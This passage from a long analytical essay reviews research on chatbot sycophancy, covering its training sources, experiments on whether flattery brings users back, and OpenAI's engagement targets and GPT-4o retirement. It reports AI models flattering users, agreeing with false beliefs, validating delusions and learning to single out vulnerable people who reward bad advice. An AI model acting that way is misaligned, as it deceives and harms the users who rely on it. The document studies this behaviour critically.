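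The experiments show that feedback of this kind can turn a safety-trained model into a harmful one, but not how often real feedback is like this. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harmful replies in some settings, and they acknowledge that bookings that always fail and rewarding bad habits are unrealistic. They did not test real users because of cost and ethical problems. The 2% result makes the lack of realism less serious, since the effect requires only a small minority of users to give a thumbs-up to bad advice they wanted to hear.

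### Sycophancy without user ratings

If approval were the only cause, models would become sycophantic mainly when they start to learn from preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this in OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, three small models whose developers released versions from successive training stages. It tested whether each version gave up correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions, and flattered or indulged people who asked for personal advice.

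Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. After fine-tuning on example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. On the personal-advice test, for example, Tülu 3's score rose from 47.5% as a base model to 74.5% after fine-tuning on example answers, then fell slightly to 73.7% after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points when reinforcement learning, which followed preference training, rewarded verifiably correct answers.

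Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly the training examples activated it. In two of the three models, example answers activated the pattern about as strongly as preference data did, and every model had seen at least seven times as many example answers as preference examples. But in all three models, the preferred answers in the preference data activated the pattern more than the rejected ones, so preference training was still pushing towards sycophancy, even if the models had already learned some of it from the example answers.

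Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reached a different conclusion about OLMo 3, tracing its sycophancy mainly to data that no user had rated. They asked the model factual questions and objected to its correct answers. The share of these answers it wrongly changed rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. In the data mainly responsible, the developers had marked answers from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred and answers from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected, because the larger model's answers are generally better.

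The larger model was also 22.5 times as sycophantic on the same test, and OLMo 3 learned this sycophancy along with the better answers. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. The examples looked harmless, since only 11 in the whole preference dataset (0.004%) involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples from the dataset made little difference.

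The two studies' findings are closer than they seem. Both found that preference training slightly reduced Tülu 3's tendency to abandon correct answers. For OLMo 3, Yang and colleagues measured an increase of only 3.3 points, but their test used a series of increasingly forceful objections, and the model already gave way 60.5% of the time before preference training. Preference training may show a larger effect on a gentler test. The size of the effect also depends on which pairs of answers developers choose.

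Neither study completely rules out human approval as a cause. Yang and colleagues note that much of the fine-tuning data came from advanced commercial models that had already been through preference training. Flattery that people rewarded in those models could have passed into the example answers used to train later models.

Developers can also introduce sycophancy through written instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge reward a small Llama model's answers according to rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The prompt used to write the rubrics never mentioned sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training on rubrics that emphasised such values, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% after training on rubrics that favoured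 the opposite values. The researchers had chosen these 20 values because they were likely to have this effect. With 20 random values, the differences went in both directions.

Models can also become more sycophantic without further training. In the same study, placing a short profile of the user before a question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by between 0.3 and 21.4 points, with an average of 7. A chatbot's memory feature may give the model similar information, so a feature meant to make a subscription more useful could also make the chatbot more sycophantic.

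### Who decides what to reward

The experiments show that training can produce sycophancy even when the developer has no revenue motive. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 come from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which gives its models away, yet their final versions sided with the user's stated opinion 93.5% of the time in tests by Yang and colleagues. Some of the training data came from commercial models, so commercial decisions at other developers may have had an influence.

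Revenue may still matter, because a company chooses how much weight to give user approval in training. Suppose its reward gives approval a weight of w and accuracy a weight of 1 − w. If agreeing with the user scores 0.41 points higher on approval, as in the antibiotics example, and correcting the user scores 1 point higher on accuracy, training favours agreement only when w is above about 0.71. OpenAI changed this kind of balance when it added its thumbs-up signal in April 2025.

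Commercial motives can influence that choice. Williams and colleagues mention that user feedback is attractive to train on because it costs the company nothing to collect and because higher satisfaction or engagement can increase use of the product. Neither reason depends on advertising, since a subscription company saves just as much on paid raters and may also gain if more satisfied users stay longer.

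To stop training from increasing sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the antibiotics example, a penalty of 0.41 points would exactly cancel the raters' bias and leave the model agreeing 30% of the time, as before training. They have proved that their method changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing an increase in sycophancy, but they have not tested it in full training. The method also needs a reliable way to detect when the model agrees with a false belief. Even with such a detector, a company might hesitate to use the penalty if users rated the more candid model lower or used it less.

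Paid raters have their own biases, but they offer a protection that users' feedback does not. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. When the user is also the rater, the model can pick up from the conversation who is easy to please. A company that replaces paid raters with its customers' feedback therefore saves money but makes it easier for the model to single out vulnerable people. The company may also gain subscribers, if real users come back to a chatbot that flatters them.

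## Experiments on whether users return to flattering chatbots

Much of the argument about advertising depends on whether flattery brings real users back. If it does, companies funded by subscriptions, upgrades or ads all have a reason to supply it, because they all need people to return, and removing ads would not change that. If flattery puts users off, a company that depends on renewals should want less of it, and the flattery in ad-free chatbots must come from something else, such as careless training. Users might also rate flattering answers highly without returning more often, in which case training on ratings would produce sycophancy from which nobody profits.

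In OpenAI's A/B test, users reportedly came back more often to a version of GPT-4o called HH, which suggests that flattery helps retention. But HH may have differed from the other versions tested in more than flattery. Researchers can isolate the effect of flattery by varying it and keeping the rest of the chatbot the same.

### Approval and condemnation after a quarrel

The best-known experiments concern personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compares 11 models with human advisers. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the humans (Reddit commenters and professional columnists) endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of the answers that took a clear position. The models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to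 be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

The figures for personal advice leave out answers that took no clear side. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that these made up more than half of every model's replies. Among the clear answers, endorsement rates ranged from 77% to 94% across models. Two models, both made by Mistral, scored 77% and 90%, so how a developer earns money is unlikely to explain much of the variation.

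The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels taken from Reddit. In one quarrel, a man announced his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house three weeks after the brother's wife had miscarried. Participants read a reply that said they were either in the right or in the wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, and the second varied whether participants believed an AI or a person had written it.

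In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, and told both to stay polite. Participants in all three experiments then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering version in points on that scale.

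| Experiment | Participants | Likelihood of returning | Willingness to repair the conflict | Feeling in the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +0.83 | −1.34 | +2.07 |
| Imagined quarrel, AI or human label | 801 | +0.96 | −1.04 | +1.55 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.61 | −0.49 | +1.03 |

All of these effects are statistically significant. Controlling for age, personality, attitudes to AI and other traits in the live study hardly changed the estimates, which were +0.51 for returning, −0.51 for repairing the conflict and +1.06 for feeling in the right. Participants also trusted the flattering version more and thought its answers were better.

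Flattery had a real but moderate effect on willingness to return. The confidence interval in the live study implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the flattering version raised the average by about 0.3 standard deviations. Assuming a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person who had talked to the flattering version would report greater willingness to return than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 59% of the time.

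In the second experiment, AI wrote all the replies but some were labelled as written by a person, so the effect of flattery can be compared with people's preference for human advice. A critical reply scored an estimated 0.67 points higher for returning when it was labelled as human. Flattery raised the score of an AI-labelled reply by an estimated 0.96 points, so a flattering reply labelled as AI did at least as well as a critical one labelled as human. The 0.29-point difference between them is too small to be sure of. Participants trusted the supposed AI less than the supposed person, but its flattery changed their view of the quarrel just as much.

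Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it encourages people to adopt and use a product, but their live study supports only part of this. The flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do, while the other chatbot condemned everyone. Because the researchers had deliberately recruited people with ambiguous conflicts, the second chatbot must have condemned some who had done little wrong and had good reason not to return. A balanced chatbot might have done as well as the flattering one. The researchers left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

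This objection applies less to the imagined quarrels, because Reddit users had agreed that the post's author was at fault, so the critical reply was at least defensible. People still preferred the flattering reply, although they were judging advice about a stranger's behaviour.

### Making an ordinary chatbot more flattering

Companies are unlikely to sell a chatbot that condemns its customers, so their practical choice is whether to make an existing chatbot somewhat more or less agreeable. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested making one more agreeable.

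The experiment's 1,510 participants each worked through ten tasks from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or deciding how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. In about two-thirds of the tasks, they then talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding. The ordinary version of the chatbot had instructions meant to imitate products like ChatGPT. The more flattering version had the same instructions plus one to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The ordinary version supported the participant's leaning in 62% of the considerations it raised, compared with 77% for the flattering version.

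After each chat, participants said how useful and enjoyable it was and whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a randomly selected 1% of participants, so everyone had some reason to answer honestly.

Participants found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though this difference was marginally significant (p < 0.10). With about 5,000 chats for each version, that result implies a gap of at most about two percentage points. The more flattering version made participants surer of their decisions, so they did not simply prefer whichever chatbot gave them more confidence.

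This is evidence against the idea that users always want more flattery, but the tasks may have made flattery unusually unattractive. Most of them paid real money, and several gave a $3 bonus for a correct answer. A participant working out a tax bill gains nothing from hearing that a wrong estimate is sensible. Few people want moral support over a tax calculation, but someone who has hurt a friend may want reassurance more than information.

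### Making an ordinary chatbot more accurate

A company could also make its chatbot less agreeable without making it hostile. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One had no special instructions. An "objective" version had to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful and helpful. A "soft-sycophantic" version supported the user and criticised only gently, and a "hard-sycophantic" version agreed even when that meant getting facts wrong.

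Standard tests confirmed that the versions behaved differently. In one, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. The objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the hard-sycophantic version 8.7%.

In the first of two studies, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In the second, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from the chatbot. Participants rated the objective version of the chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They rated the two sycophantic versions about the same as the ordinary version. The finished emails were of similar quality whichever version people used.

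Naveed and Fain mention an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Their own participants apparently liked it less in practice. The result also partly answers the objection to the quarrel experiments. Unlike the critical chatbot in the live study, the objective version did not have to condemn everyone. It was told to point out problems in people's reasoning and to disagree when appropriate, without being needlessly harsh, but people still liked it less than a chatbot that gave in more easily.

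The lack of a difference between the ordinary and sycophantic versions is weaker evidence, because each study had only about 50 people per version and could easily have missed a moderate preference for extra flattery. With groups of that size and one rating per person, a study has roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as the effect on returning in the live quarrel study. Repeated ratings from the same people would improve those odds somewhat.

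### Flattery that users notice

Many people say they dislike flattery from chatbots. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* analysed 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Users recognised flattery from stock openings such as "Beautiful" and "Perfect", or from answers that changed with the wording of the question. Others tested for it. One person, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, deliberately proposed weak business ideas and concluded that it was a "yes man". Some compared ChatGPT's answers with Claude's or Gemini's, or gave it instructions meant to reduce praise.

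About 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern, by the researchers' rough word-based estimate. They found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so people who had noticed it were bound to be over-represented. Users who complain also don't necessarily leave, and someone who writes instructions to make ChatGPT blunter evidently plans to keep using it. Users dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often wanted the affirmation.

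Participants in the quarrel experiments rarely seem to have recognised flattery in this way. Many described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues found such descriptions about equally common for the flattering and critical chatbots. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, said in a Stanford article (2026) that users know models flatter them. They may know this in general and still believe a particular reply that takes their side. In the second experiment, flattery had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective.

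People may therefore tire of praise but remain receptive to one-sided advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the share of arguments that supported a participant's leaning predicted the effect on decisions better than flattering language did. A company that removed phrases like "Great question!" could reduce complaints without making its chatbot much more candid.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

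Most of the disagreement between these experiments disappears when their comparisons are ordered by how much the chatbots flattered people. People preferred a chatbot that approved of them about as much as commercial products do to one that condemned them. They also preferred an ordinary chatbot to a polite one that put accuracy first. Making an ordinary chatbot more flattering produced no detectable gain in one experiment and a small loss in another. Companies therefore seem to lose some approval by reducing flattery, but gain little or none by adding more.

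The kind of task probably matters too, but no experiment has tested the same chatbot versions on both quarrels and paid decisions. Nor has anyone shown how well people's stated intentions predict whether they return. The quarrel experiments asked participants how likely they were to return, but their answers didn't commit them to anything. The choice of a chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* is better evidence because it had a small chance of taking effect. Even so, the participants were already being paid to stay for an hour, and they were choosing a chatbot for only one more short chat.

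Subscribers decide every month whether to keep paying, after many conversations and perhaps after learning that some of the advice was bad. None of these experiments followed people for that long. In the decision experiment, the effects on choices showed no trend over the ten tasks, and people who used AI at least weekly were no easier to push towards their initial leaning than less frequent users. That is mildly reassuring about regular use, but people have little chance to become attached to a chatbot during an hour of unrelated tasks. The users who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o had often been talking to it for months.

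Academic experiments are also too small to detect changes in retention that would matter to a company. In the earlier example of a subscription with a $17 monthly margin, cutting monthly cancellations from 5% to 4.9% would raise the value of an average subscriber from $340 to about $347. For a company with a million subscribers, that is worth about $7 million. An experiment would need about 740,000 subscribers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a change over one month. Only the companies can run a test of that size, and they rarely publish the results.

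The experiments provide even less evidence about the length of conversations, where the incentives of ad-funded and subscription companies differ most. The live quarrel study fixed the number of rounds at eight, the decision study stopped each chat after four minutes, and Naveed and Fain allowed at most seven exchanges on each policy question. These limits prevented the studies from properly measuring whether flattery makes people talk for longer.

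### Whether companies already supply the flattery users want

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests that existing chatbots may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best. The researchers sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary version in the experiment, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. If users kept rewarding extra flattery, competition should have increased sycophancy over time. However, developers' efforts to reduce sycophancy after the GPT-4o episode could also have kept it from rising.

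The first quarrel experiment also provides tentative evidence that flattery may add less to a reply's appeal when the reply is already friendly. In the regression that Cheng and colleagues reported in the earlier version of their paper, flattery raised the likelihood of returning by 0.83 points when the reply was neutral in tone, but by only about 0.26 when it was warm. This difference was no longer statistically significant after the published paper's correction for testing many outcomes.

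There are two reasons to doubt that companies have reached a true maximum. First, the results fit a plateau as well as a peak. On a plateau, users would hardly punish a company for adding flattery, and the level could drift upwards for other reasons, such as a change in training. Second, the researchers produced the extra flattery by adding an instruction to a finished model, which may have made the flattery clumsy. A company that trains on millions of user choices could find forms of flattery that people like much better. In OpenAI's A/B test, users preferred HH to their existing version, which was already somewhat sycophantic.

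If the suggestion is right, it is only partly reassuring, because the amount of agreement users like best may still be more than is good for them. The ordinary version in the decision experiment reduced people's errors on questions with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations. But the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini also gave way to wrong claims far more often than the objective version, which people liked less. A company whose chatbot was at the bliss point would gain nothing by adding flattery and could lose users by removing it. Pressure to retain users would then keep sycophancy roughly where it is, whether revenue came from subscriptions or ads.

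An average can also hide large differences between users. Suppose 80% of users would be 1 percentage point less likely to return to a more flattering chatbot, while the other 20% would be 4 points more likely. The average effect would be zero, so an experiment that measured it would find no demand for flattery. A company that could tell the groups apart would still gain by flattering the 20%, who might include the isolated or distressed users described on Reddit. Experiments with simulated users have already shown that a model can learn to make such distinctions from feedback.

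A trial registered in May 2026, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026), is designed to measure these individual differences. Each participant will answer 30 multiple-choice questions and rate an AI's answers to them. The trial separately varies whether the AI is correct and whether it agrees with the participant. Participants will rate the answers before and after learning which ones were correct. The early ratings resemble the data that companies train on. Comparing them with the later ratings could show how much of the preference for agreement remains once people know that the agreeable answer was wrong.

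## ChatGPT's active-user targets and the free-to-paid funnel

Academic experiments on flattery have not followed people long enough to see who keeps coming back to a chatbot. OpenAI has that data because it has tracked return visits to ChatGPT since early 2023. In 2025, it also set its staff a target for daily users. OpenAI had a reason to track and encourage regular use long before it sold ads, because it draws its subscribers from a much larger group of free users.

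### How free users become subscribers

According to CostBench's *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing*, an individual in October 2026 could use ChatGPT for free or pay $8 a month for Go, $20 for Plus, or $100, $200 or $500 for one of three Pro plans. Businesses paid $25 a month per user.

Until August 2026, OpenAI limited how many messages people on the Free and Go tiers could send. People who reached the limit got a notification to upgrade or wait for a reset, according to ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT Removes Text Chat Limit For Free Users* (2026). Mostly heavy users see such a prompt, often during a conversation they want to continue. Sims's *ChatGPT is getting ads soon, starting with free users* reports that Go offered ten times as many interactions as the free tier when it became available in the United States in January 2026. In June, OpenAI's *Pricing* page still described Go as "Best for longer conversations".

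A message limit saves serving costs by cutting conversations short, so it works against engagement-seeking in the usual sense. But it also gives free users who want to keep talking a reason to pay, so the company gains when they want longer conversations than it allows.

In August 2026, OpenAI removed the limit on text chats for the Free and Go tiers but kept limits on file uploads, images and voice. It also made GPT-5.6 Luna the new default model for those tiers and GPT-5.6 Sol the new default for Plus and Pro. OpenAI said it was making better intelligence easier to access. Free and Go carried ads by then, so longer conversations could bring in revenue, but a cheaper model would also have made unlimited chat easier to afford.

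In December 2026, RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reported the latest totals of 1.2 billion weekly active users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. The Chinese technology site IT之家 compiled the earlier figures in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The table shows both counts and the share of users who pay. All the numbers are approximate, and those for paying users in 2024 and 2025 are media estimates.

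| Date | Weekly users | Paying customers | Paying share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 300 million | 15.5 million | 5.2% |
| Mid-2025 | 700 million | 35 million | 5.0% |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 50 million consumers | 5.6% |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 59 million consumers and businesses | 6.6% |
| December 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million consumers and businesses | 8.3% |

The paying share stayed close to 5% while the weekly audience tripled. In October 2024, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had said that 5% to 6% of free users signed up for the paid product, according to PYMNTS (2024). Part of the apparent jump in the December 2026 figure comes from counting business customers. With businesses included in both months, the share rose from about 6.6% in February to 8.3% in December, and the combined total doesn't show whether consumers or businesses account for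 the rise.

If the share of users who pay stays steady, a company gains subscribers mainly by gaining users. OpenAI's forecasts relied more on user growth than on a rising paying share. Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030* cites a report by The Information that the company expected 8.5% of 2.6 billion weekly users to subscribe by then. That would be 6.3 times as many subscribers as in July 2025, with 3.7 times as many users and a paying share 1.7 times as high.

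Totals like these do not show how many subscribers cancel. In February 2026, OpenAI said that January and February were on course to be its best months ever for new subscribers, as 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months* reported, but a company can gain many subscribers while losing many others. To use invented monthly rates, suppose ChatGPT has 850 million free users, of whom 0.3% upgrade each month, and 5% of its subscribers cancel each month. About 2.55 million people subscribe every month, and the number of subscribers levels off when the same number cancel, at 2.55 million / 0.05 = 51 million, which is close to the real total in early 2026. With 5% more free users, it would level off at about 53.6 million. If instead the upgrade rate rose by a tenth, to 0.33%, it would reach 56.1 million, and if only the cancellation rate changed, falling to 4%, it would reach 63.8 million.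 A chatbot that people return to often is likely to have more free users, a higher upgrade rate and a lower cancellation rate.

Investors also consider audience size. OpenAI first announced its 900 million weekly users together with a $110 billion funding round, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI*, and CIOL reported that the round valued the company at $730 billion before the new money. That is about $811 per weekly user, or $14,600 per consumer subscriber, which equals about 61 years of Plus payments. The subscriber figure exaggerates what investors expected from each subscriber, because OpenAI also sells to businesses and software developers, but investors were still paying for future growth. Some may have expected that growth to come from ads, which had just begun, but a company that sold only subscriptions would also need a growing audience to justify such a price.

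### From tracking usage to "Code Orange"

Before ChatGPT, Nick Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI judged itself by whether research demonstrations such as the image generator DALL-E impressed people, rather than by how many people used its products. Turley, who had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022 to help it develop products that made money. In early 2023, OpenAI hired a measurement company that tracked how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. OpenAI later bought the company.

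The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 presented ChatGPT as a "super assistant" that would compete with human interaction. The Decoder quotes only a few words of the paper, and they do not show that anyone designed ChatGPT to replace friends.

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That inference was already doubtful, because users had reportedly also returned more often to HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. In its August 2025 statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI said it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but did not explain how it would distinguish healthy return visits from unhealthy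 ones.

The same statement introduced reminders to take a break. After a long session, the user saw a pop-up question about whether this was a good time to stop, with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". A subscription company loses little revenue from such a reminder, because the user may still return the next day. The statement included no evidence that the reminders shortened anyone's sessions.

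In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told the Times that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

This target was lower than ChatGPT's recent growth might suggest. Weekly users had doubled from 400 million in February to 800 million in October, an average rise of about 9% a month. The Times does not say whether OpenAI expected growth to slow, as it did over the following months, or wanted the 5% on top of growth it already expected.

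A daily target, unlike a weekly one, also rewards getting existing users to return on more days each week. The average number of daily users equals the number of weekly users multiplied by the average number of days a week they use the product, divided by seven. If 800 million people used ChatGPT an average of three days a week, it would have about 343 million daily users. OpenAI could raise that by 5% without attracting anyone new by increasing the average from 3 days to 3.15. The length of conversations would make no difference, because someone who sends one message counts as much as someone who sends two hundred. The target therefore encouraged staff to make ChatGPT more of a habit, but gave them no direct reason to prolong conversations.

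Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report which changes followed from the memo or whether OpenAI met its active-user target. Staff could have pursued the target with faster answers or better search, but Turley complained that a safer model had failed to connect with people. In the middle of that month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT more companionable again. By the time of the Times investigation, users could choose a friendlier personality, and the company planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

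A defender of the business-model hypothesis could reply that OpenAI was already preparing for ads. Sims dates the first signs to October 2025, when The Information reported that the company had hired hundreds of former Meta employees. Advertisers value an audience that visits every day, and the timing makes this reply stronger for Code Orange than for earlier decisions. However, OpenAI had started measuring daily use more than two years before, and in the reported parts of his message, Turley mentions competitors but not advertisers.

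OpenAI continued to emphasise growth after the ads began. In a November 2026 interview for Kantrowitz's *OpenAI*, Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said that weekly users had risen from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in two months and that the company was "very focused" on how fast ChatGPT was growing.

OpenAI also presents heavier use as a success. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people "deepened and expanded" their use. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (2026), people who had used ChatGPT for six months sent about 50% more messages a day than when they started and tried twice as many kinds of task. The wider range of tasks suggests that they found it more useful, so the extra messages are not necessarily a sign of dependence.

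Some of the increase could also come from light users being more likely to leave. Suppose half of new users send 4 messages a day and the other half send 12, an average of 8. If every light user leaves within six months, the average among those who remain is 12, a rise of 50%, even though none of them sends more messages than before. This is an extreme case, but a company that looks only at its remaining users can easily mistake the departure of light users for growing enthusiasm.

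### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI tried to make ChatGPT safer with GPT-5, released in August 2025, but some of the chatbot's most committed users resented the change. The new model validated users less than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models that October. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told the Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but could not recognise harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

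OpenAI had planned to remove GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days Altman said paying users could keep it. He wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). He added that OpenAI would watch how many people used the model before deciding when to retire it.

Free users who missed GPT-4o now had to subscribe to get it back. OpenAI may have restricted access simply to save money, since running a second model for hundreds of millions of people would have been expensive. But the restriction also gave free users who were attached to GPT-4o a reason to upgrade, and gave subscribers a reason not to cancel.

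OpenAI (2026) later explained that some Plus and Pro users had wanted more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company said this feedback directly shaped the next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI said that these improvements were in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose the old model each day.

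On 13 February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ordinary chats. Business, Enterprise and education customers could use it inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page, and software developers could still pay for access. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users were building their own versions of the model through this developer access. One wrote on X that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved. A week before the removal, during a live podcast with Altman, a host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat.

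### How many people wanted it

Fortune's estimate of 100,000 daily GPT-4o users is too low. It takes 0.1% of an assumed 100 million daily ChatGPT users, but OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. Each weekly user is active on at least one day in seven, so daily users must have averaged at least one-seventh of those totals, or about 114 million and 129 million respectively.

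The true number was probably much higher, since many people use ChatGPT on several days a week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries already wrote of "hundreds of millions of users a day" in spring 2025, and 0.1% of that would be 200,000 or more people choosing GPT-4o. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of weekly users, the figure would be 800,000 to 900,000. A few hundred thousand seems the most reasonable estimate.

The percentage also understates demand among people who could choose the model, because most ChatGPT users did not pay and so could not select GPT-4o. If 5.6% of users were subscribers and all the GPT-4o users came from that group, about 1.8% of subscribers chose it on a given day. That estimate may be somewhat too high, since subscribers probably visit more often and so make up a larger share of daily users. But it may not count everyone who liked GPT-4o, since the model was no longer the default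 and some subscribers may not have bothered to select it.

Even on the highest estimate, OpenAI risked losing fewer than 2% of its consumer subscribers by retiring the model, so the retirement is weak evidence that the company would give up a warm and agreeable chatbot when many subscribers wanted it. The notice did not cite sycophancy or safety as a reason. OpenAI had restored the model within days of an earlier removal in August 2025, when it knew less about how many people might cancel.

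The users' protest is better evidence of what subscriptions reward. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues assume that people will pay less for a service that leaves them worse off, but some ChatGPT subscribers were willing to pay for GPT-4o and objected to a replacement that experts considered safer. Many may have benefited from GPT-4o or used it mainly for writing. But anyone it harmed by agreeing too readily could still have been satisfied with the service.

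OpenAI's controls for warmth and enthusiasm are useful if they change only the tone, since a chatbot can be kind while telling someone they are wrong. If a friendlier setting also makes ChatGPT more likely to agree with mistakes, users who choose it may get more sycophancy without knowing it.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-5 also counts against the simple view that companies keep whatever brings people back. It released a less validating model and kept it as the default despite complaints, rather than switching back to GPT-4o. By November 2025 it faced five wrongful death lawsuits, so legal risk may have influenced how far it was willing to go to please users. It made later models warmer, but the most attached users still complained that GPT-5.2 was cold and that its safeguards discouraged the kind of relationship they'd had with GPT-4o.

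## Studies of emotional dependence on ChatGPT

The subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back were attached to it, but not necessarily emotionally dependent on it. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked for emotional dependence among ChatGPT users in two linked studies published in spring 2025, almost a year before ChatGPT began showing ads.

### What OpenAI learned from heavy users

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, first studied people who used Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for talking to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of these people with "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. In November 2024, a pop-up on the ChatGPT website invited both groups to answer 11 questions, and 4,076 people did, including 1,743 power users.

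The two groups gave broadly similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, and to feel distressed when its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of each group considered it a friend. Since people chose whether to respond, the survey cannot show how common these feelings are among all users.

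The researchers also had a language model label more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling someone by a pet name. Nobody at OpenAI read the conversations. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, most people's conversations rarely or never contained a given sign. But in the top tenth of users for each sign, it appeared regularly, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide a problem confined to so small a group.

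The labels, which identify emotional conversation rather than dependence, partly matched what users reported in the survey. Users who called ChatGPT a friend also had more conversations with emotional signs, though only about 400 people had provided both kinds of data.

### A month-long trial of 981 people

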